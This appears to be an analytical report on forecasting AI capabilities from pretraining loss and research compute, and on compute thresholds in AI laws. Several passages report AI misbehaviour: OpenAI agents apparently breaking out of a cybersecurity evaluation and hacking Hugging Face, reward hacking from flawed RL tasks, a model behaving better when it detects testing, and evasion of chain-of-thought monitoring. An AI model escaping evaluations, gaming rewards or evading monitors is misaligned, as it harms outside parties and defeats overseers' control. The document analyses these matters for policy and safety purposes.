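Anthropic's curve does not have such a clear break. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. It then fell more slowly, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 0.237 later that year, a faster fall than in the previous two years but roughly the same pace as at the start. Including unreleased models makes the recent fall look steeper, because the best of them had reached 0.225 by November. But unreleased models are by definition ahead of released ones, and Anthropic gave no losses for unreleased models from earlier years to compare them with.

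### The proposal to limit loss

Pachocki published the figures as part of a proposal that frontier developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. One milestone he suggests is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning to look for bad intentions. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so this monitoring becomes less useful.

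Loss has some advantages as a basis for limits. Benchmarks become useless once models score close to 100%, whereas developers can compare models on the same text for many years. They can also measure loss before RL begins to teach the model to act as an agent. A low loss may also be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki reports that results on unsolved mathematics problems started coming in quick succession when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

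He expects more transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, though he does not know what they will be. At its pace since February, OpenAI would get from 0.732, the figure for its unreleased model, to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. Before anyone uses a model in that range, he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, how to check their safety cases and what to disclose. He did not propose a value for the limit, a way to enforce it or anyone to check the measurements.

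The relationship between loss and particular abilities is also known only in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

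His most important objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns through RL. He compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table also includes some of Anthropic's later models. Losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
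| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Scores rose by more than ten points across the three Sonnet models with no change in loss. A limit of 0.89 in early 2025 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI's public scores show a similar gap, with GPT-4.5 at 137 (interval 131 to 139) and o3 at 147 (144 to 149), so the difference is unlikely to be noise, although the smaller gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 could be.

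Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be too easy to evade. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, or by adding other objectives, without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. A developer could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results.

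*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises a similar worry, pointing out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text contain a Z, and the model gives each a probability of one in a million. Its average loss would rise by about 0.13, enough to hide all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor would notice something so crude, but might miss a change to the learning rate. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development.

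Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models with much more RL, which he thinks is more dangerous. A flaw in how an RL task is scored can teach a model to pursue high scores by bad means, and Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to flawed tasks. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through post-training together, misaligned behaviour was less common in models with stronger base models. The audit scores, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

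Kaplan acknowledges that four models from one company are weak evidence for this. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretraining could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

The objection about RL is the strongest of the three and is enough to rule out using loss as the only limit. Pachocki does not really dispute it, since he mentions "other measurements" in his proposal and, as Larsen and colleagues note, listed progress outside pretraining among its difficulties. Kaplan wants developers to keep tracking loss as an early warning, and also to track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

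### Why scores rose faster after 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts, also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applies a longer test to four measures, including these two and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

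The obvious explanation is RL, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The losses of OpenAI's models support this. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the public ECI score rose by about 22 points while loss fell by only 0.011. If loss and ECI score had kept the relationship they had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that fall would have raised the score by about one point. Nearly all the rest must have come from post-training and from letting models reason for longer before answering, which RL taught them to do effectively. The break in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning model, but Epoch AI estimated that date by fitting lines to scattered scores, so it could easily be off by that much.

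However, nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing LessWrong thread, that the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Many people attribute that later change to coding agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it happened just because Anthropic started large-scale RL later.

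This is plausible, but RL was already improving Anthropic's models in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nearly eight points over its predecessor on what seems to be the same base model. A late start on RL cannot be the whole explanation unless Anthropic greatly increased its RL later that year. METR thinks AI assistance is the more likely cause. The public scores are not enough to tell which is right, because both causes would affect them in the same way.

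RL also poorly explains what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but its ECI scores did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, which loss does not measure. If models improved quickly at using long answers in 2024 and 2025, their scores could have risen while loss stood still. Lower loss could then have kept scores rising at about the same rate.

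A forecaster who extended the ECI trend would have done better in 2026 than one who tried to derive scores from loss. But extending the trend would not have worked in early 2024, when it was about to change.

### What run size still predicts

The size of a training run predicts capability well when a developer changes little else. Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models on similar amounts of text, so their training compute rises roughly in line with their parameters. The model with 8 billion parameters scores 115 on Epoch AI's index, the one with 70 billion scores 125 and the one with 405 billion scores 128. But five months later Meta released Llama 3.3, which scores 127 with only 70 billion parameters.

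Run size is a much weaker predictor of capability across companies and methods. Grok 3 was the largest known run when xAI released it in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it scores 138.7. DeepSeek's R1 came out a month earlier and scores 139.3, though it took only about a hundredth as much compute (roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP including RL, by the figures given earlier). R1 reasons at length before it answers, which seems to have made up for the smaller training run.

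GPT-4.5's loss suggests that larger runs were still working, although the model is often treated as proof that they had stopped. OpenAI did not release another model with a loss as low until February 2026, a year later. The larger run performed in line with the scaling law, and GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o. But OpenAI found that it could gain more from RL at the time, and at lower cost.

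Some evidence also suggests that the best models still need large runs. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.045 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, its biggest step since GPT-4, and Astra was the company's largest training project. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores and found that the scores fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by faster progress. This is only suggestive, because dprkay had to guess which unlabelled models belonged to the Mythos family. Transformer reported a similar argument in 2025, that runs had stopped growing mainly because of temporary limits such as the time needed to build data centres.

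McCandlish's disclosure means that some models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP have advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Model size also seems to make only a modest difference within Anthropic's current range. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and the smaller Opus 5.5 scores 177.4, while Fable gained almost ten points between versions 5 and 5.2.

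The most capable models come from companies near the top of compute spending. This is weaker evidence for forecasting capabilities from run size than it seems, because those companies also spend the most on experiments, synthetic data and RL, any of which could explain their success.

A forecast based on size alone would add little to what is already known about Anthropic's next model. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run planned for January 2027 will use about five times as much compute as the first version of Fable. If the methods were the same as Fable's, the scaling law predicts that loss would fall from 0.250 to about 0.231. One of Anthropic's unreleased models had already reached 0.231 in September. To predict how far below 0.231 the new model's loss will be, a forecaster also has to estimate how much Anthropic's methods have improved, which depends partly on how much compute it has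 used for research.

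## Forecasting progress from total research compute

Forecasters can also start from the resources a company puts into research. In this approach, improvement in training methods, or algorithmic progress, depends on research labour and research compute. Research labour is the work of the people and AI agents who think of ideas and write the code to test them. Research compute matters because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. This makes experiments more important to a forecast than the size of any single training run.

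### The labour-and-compute formula

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combines the two inputs in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

The rate of progress is how fast methods are improving at a given moment. Labour measures how fast the staff work, so tripling it is equivalent to everyone doing everything three times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Hiring three times as many people would help much less. Research compute here means compute for experiments, because Greenblatt counts the growth of training runs separately. The exponents mean that a 1% increase in labour speeds up progress by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in compute by about 0.45%.

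Suppose AI agents triple a company's research labour while its research compute stays the same. Progress becomes only 3^0.55 = 1.83 times as fast, because there are many more ideas to test on the same chips. If research compute also triples, progress becomes 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast.

The second result holds for any two exponents that add up to 1, but the first depends on their values. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give 1.39 and 2.16 instead of 1.83.

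Algorithmic progress is only part of overall AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of the total to larger training runs. If the runs keep growing at their usual pace, tripling labour makes overall progress about 1.55 times as fast (2/3 × 1.83 + 1/3), and tripling both inputs makes it about 2.33 times as fast.

The formula also doesn't account for good ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that tripling compute every year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year. In standard growth models, research input has to keep growing like this just to hold progress at a steady exponential rate. So if a company's research compute has tripled every year for some time, another tripling won't necessarily speed up progress, because that requires at least one input to grow faster than before.

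### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI has sped up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

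*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented", but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

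To estimate the acceleration, METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

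METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected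 to find much acceleration, which makes its judgement somewhat more credible.

An earlier case shows how much the public version of such a finding can leave out. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

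### How much of the credit belongs to compute

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's 80% figure attributes too much to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each research chip becomes more valuable. A company would then want to expand its research compute in proportion.

If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, Greenblatt's formula gives K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, so labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% left for other causes. This breakdown appears in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

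METR's interviews give the argument some support. One Anthropic researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and another said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute.

His calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, which he accepts is probably false. To expand research, Anthropic has to either buy more chips, which recently has often meant paying high short-term prices, or take chips away from customers and final training runs.

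The model can include rising chip costs. Suppose the cost of an additional chip is multiplied by 2^m each time research compute doubles, and the company keeps adding chips until the next one costs more than it is worth. If the value of progress is proportional to its speed, research compute grows by a factor of K^(0.55/(0.55 + m)), and AI's share of the combined effect is (0.55 + m)/(1 + m).

| Rise in the cost of an additional chip per doubling | Growth in research compute if AI doubles labour | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
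|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 1.7-fold | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 1.4-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.3-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 1.2-fold | 81% | 64% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's answer that AI would reach 80% only if this cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, as in the last row. That makes METR's figure look high. But Tadepalli's own claim that AI deserves less than half of the credit is wrong if the cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling, which is easy to believe when chips are scarce.

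Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute into research. Tadepalli, however, would be "shocked" if frontier developers did not constantly review how they allocate it. He calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Again, a much smaller delay would overturn his headline claim. If Anthropic had made three quarters of the adjustment by then, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be about half.

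The exponents matter just as much. If chip costs were constant, AI would account for 56% of the acceleration with a labour exponent of 0.7, and 24% with an exponent of 0.3. Tadepalli favours a low labour exponent because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, and a company that spends efficiently should pay for each input in proportion to what it contributes.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's research compute has been growing faster than before, as it must have been to explain an acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, with much the same rate in 2026. These public totals show no obvious jump, though Anthropic may have moved compute from customers to research.

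Estimates of how much AI helps researchers provide a rough test of the two accounts. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Because Greenblatt attributes a third of progress to larger training runs, algorithmic progress must have become about twice as fast to produce this speedup. AI would have had to increase research labour about 3.7-fold to achieve that without extra research compute, but doubling labour would have been enough if research compute had also doubled.

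Greenblatt's own estimate, made after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, was only 1.55-fold. In July, Kwa estimated about 2.5-fold. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not sped up the rest of their work, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this slightly because AI speeds up unimportant code the most, and he warned that AI may also write longer code for the same purpose.

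Both estimates are well below 3.7, which favours Tadepalli, although Anthropic's models have improved since then. In a survey Anthropic ran in March, the median employee estimated a fourfold gain, but such reports are unreliable. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Research compute therefore probably deserves some of the credit, but the claim that AI deserves less than half is much less certain. METR and Tadepalli may also disagree less than it seems. METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra compute because only AI made that compute worth having. Whether the credit goes to AI or to compute still matters for forecasts, since under Tadepalli's account a shortage of chips would slow progress even if AI agents kept improving. It also matters for proposals to cap research compute.

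### Whether scarce compute limits AI-driven research

Greenblatt's formula assumes that more labour always helps, however little compute there is. Economists use a more general formula when they are unsure how well one input can replace another. Kwa applies it to coding and other research work, and the same form can describe labour and compute:

rate of progress = [0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

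The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. The table shows how much progress speeds up when labour grows and compute does not.

| Increase in labour | Hard to replace compute (σ = 0.5) | Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | Easy to replace compute (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
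| 100-fold | 2.2 | 12.6 | 35 |

The three versions predict such similar progress for a threefold increase that it would be hard to distinguish them using evidence from today's companies, but their predictions for a hundredfold increase are very different. In the first version, progress could never become more than 2.2 times as fast without more chips. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to his own formula, but trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

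*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a disagreement among experts. Some expect AI to find algorithms that make AI better at finding algorithms, until several years of progress happen in one. They call this a software intelligence explosion because it would need no additional hardware. Others expect AI to speed up research but think that scarce compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, would keep the speedup from sustaining itself.

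The case for a compute limit is that researchers cannot replace experiments with thinking. A brilliant researcher may have a better idea of what to try, but results from small models can mislead even careful teams about what works in a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few changes that help more at larger scale may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Researchers who could run only small tests would tend to underrate those changes.

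However, Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less compute than GPT-2. Better researchers could also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments well, catching bugs early and stopping hopeless runs.

Another argument for small experiments is historical, but the record is also compatible with large experiments being essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest run than it could a decade ago. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed. But the number that a single company can run may not have fallen. A developer whose budget grows a hundredfold can still use half of it for 500 experiments that each take a thousandth of the total, just as it did before.

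METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic over the following twelve months. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can add more research compute. If that is right, METR's forecast is little evidence of what would happen if Anthropic could not add more.

Google DeepMind's experience looks different from Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) describes a report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

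The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes it as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, and links it to a faster release schedule.

Both statements could be true. AI's help may have grown since the October report, or it may have kept progress steady while new ideas became harder to find. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. The October report is better evidence about pace because, unlike Kavukcuoglu's remark, it uses an index measured over time. The report shows that a company can automate most of its coding without an obvious acceleration, but not whether compute, human judgement or something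 else was limiting progress.

### What a forecaster would need

A forecast based on research inputs needs several quantities, and few of them are public.

| Quantity | What is public |
|---|---|
| Research compute over time | Total capacity at OpenAI and total spending at Anthropic, with rough estimates of the research share |
| Research labour, including AI's contribution | Code output, staff surveys and outside guesses |
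| How well labour can replace compute | Guesses, with no direct measurement at a frontier developer |
| Gains in training efficiency | Outside estimates that may miss private methods |
| How quickly new ideas get harder to find | Nothing direct; forecasters have to infer it from the other quantities |

Total compute is the best known of these. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into a number of chips, but its estimate for Anthropic is less certain. Even an exact total would not be enough to forecast research compute, because a company can double its research compute without buying more chips by serving fewer customers.

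Efficiency gains are much less certain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind existing estimates could change the estimates by close to a factor of ten. Forecasters also use past efficiency gains to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find, so an error in measuring those gains affects the whole forecast.

METR saw some of the missing figures at Anthropic, including training compute broken down by area and the company's own estimates of AI's effect on its research. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its internal data, and wants them to monitor how it allocates compute. Monthly totals starting before October 2025 would be especially useful, because they would show whether research compute grew faster once AI began to speed up the work, as Tadepalli's argument requires.

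## Laws that apply above a training compute threshold

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI by the compute used to train a single model rather than by a company's total research compute. Four laws now impose duties for models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and two earlier US federal rules would have done the same.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
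| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights (2025) | 10²⁶ | Withdrawn in May 2025, before companies had to comply |

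The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that much compute at the time. The first was probably Grok 3, which xAI released a month after President Trump revoked the order. The export rule would have restricted exports of the parameters of closed models above the same threshold.

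California, New York and Illinois kept the same compute threshold in their laws. California acted first, and its law inspired the other two, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). All three laws could be short-lived, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

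The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the European threshold of 10²⁵. At the rate used earlier, a training run at the European threshold costs about $16 million, and one at the American threshold costs about $160 million. GPT-4's training used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

### What each law counts

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or reach, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

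Under the act's preamble, the total includes computation for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". This wording is broad enough to include RL, though the list does not name it. It is less clear how far back the count should go. Running a teacher model to generate training data for a student model plausibly counts toward the total, but the teacher's own training came earlier and produced a different model. According to Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind, current policies typically count only the student's training.

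The preamble seems unlikely to include experiments, since all three of its examples feed directly into one model. Read literally, though, it might include them, because developers run experiments to improve the model.

California's definition is narrower. SB 53, as the Legislature passed it, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other "material modifications" by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Everything on its list changes the model's parameters, which producing training data does not do, and this weakens the argument that producing data counts as part of training.

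The state law also counts integer operations, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* notes, whereas the EU counts only floating-point ones. This closes a small gap in coverage, because chips can do some of a model's arithmetic with integers. Neither law adjusts for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though many chips do it in half the time.

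The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, which has no such clause.

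These differences are easy to miss because the laws are alike in most other ways. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's approach, finds growing agreement on the broad outlines but disagreement on key definitions and scope. It warns that such details have often blocked legislation.

### One model under two laws

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 2 × 10²⁵ for RL and generates synthetic data with another 1 × 10²⁵. The model also learns from a teacher model that the developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and never released. Experiments for the project used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

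| Use of compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 | Counts | Counts |
| RL | 2 | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data | 1 | Counts | Probably does not count |
| Training the teacher | 20 | Probably does not count | Counts only as a separate model |
| Experiments | 50 | Probably do not count | Do not count towards this model |
| Total for this model | 76 | 6 | 5 |
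| Threshold | – | 1 | 10 |

The EU counts 8% of the project's compute, which is already six times its threshold, so the uncertain items don't affect whether the project exceeds it. California counts 7%, which is half its threshold. Adding the synthetic data would still leave the total below California's threshold, but adding the teacher's training would raise it above the threshold, to 2.5 × 10²⁶.

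California's SB 53, however, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, whether or not it releases the model. Training the teacher therefore makes the company a "frontier developer", with duties that cover the teacher. But the smaller model, the only one the public can use, is not a "frontier model", so the duties that come with releasing one do not apply to it. An unreleased teacher would probably fall outside the EU's rules, which apply to companies that put models on the European market.

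If the teacher belonged to another company, the developer in this example would have no duties under California's law. New York's original clause was written for this situation. The student's own training would cost about $80 million, far more than the $5 million the clause required.

The experiments trigger these laws only if one of them is very large. Thousands of small runs that add up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not, but a single run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP among them would produce a frontier model under California law, like the teacher, even if that model was never released.

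Training that continues between releases also complicates the count. If the developer keeps training the released model, adding 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL each quarter, the total under California's law rises from 5 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁵ after three updates and passes the 10²⁶ threshold with the fourth. That update may be no more important than the three before it. If the developer instead restarted RL from the base model each time, only the latest round would have shaped the new model's parameters, and the total might never reach the threshold.

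The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the model above, a third is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A business that adapts the model to its own products will rarely use anywhere near that much.

In California, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used enough compute to meet the threshold. This protects a small firm that fine-tunes another company's very large model, but it also leaves a gap when two companies each do a large part of the training. If a second company added 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL to the example model, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the result would seem to be a frontier model. Yet neither company would have used 10²⁶ FLOP on it, so under the law's plain wording, that model would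 not make either company a frontier developer.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

The first serious test of California's threshold came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blamed its narrowness. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

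In November, a state review of the law found that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had kept the incident out of scope. OpenAI was very probably a frontier developer, since GPT-4.5 seems to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But SB 53 defines a reportable incident by what happens to or through a frontier model, so the law can cover a developer without covering some of its most capable models. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved.

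A lower threshold might not have been enough to make the hack reportable. Most of the incident types on SB 53's list involve death, injury or catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these. The remaining type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' behaviour met that description. To ensure that such a hack is reportable, California would therefore have to change its definitions of both an incident and a model.

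The review also recommends wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the findings. The review proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A threshold on finished models is poorly suited to capping self-improvement, because the research that leads to a successor may consist of many runs that are each too small to meet the threshold.

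SB 53 makes it hard for officials to adjust the threshold themselves. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer. Instead, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the law's three main definitions. The department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline, by which time the law will have been in force for a year.

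### Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. The best argument for it is Anthropic's own disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. If that is right, most of them are not frontier models under California's law. Anthropic still has duties under that law if it has trained at least one larger model, as it probably has with Fable, but a competitor that trained equally efficiently and kept every model just below 10²⁶ FLOP would have none.

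Without the restriction to large developers, a threshold of 10²⁵ would apply to a start-up that could raise $16 million for a training run. With the restriction, the lower threshold mostly brings in more models from companies that the law already covers. Existing state laws use revenue to define a large company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that a California bill introduced on 7 December would also lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

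The model in the example would become a frontier model in California under this proposal, because it used five times the required compute. But a small model distilled from it with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold helps the law cover large models that are trained efficiently, but it helps much less with distilled models, because the compute was used to train a different model.

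DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well as Grok 3 with a hundredth of the compute, would also fall outside these laws. Training it took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the European threshold. The EU could designate such a model individually, but California has no similar power.

### How well training compute picks out dangerous models

Cases like R1 are why many researchers doubt compute thresholds. Epoch AI and its co-authors raise three problems: laws treat every FLOP they count as contributing equally to a model's abilities, they leave out some of the compute that matters, and they don't cover what happens to a model after training.

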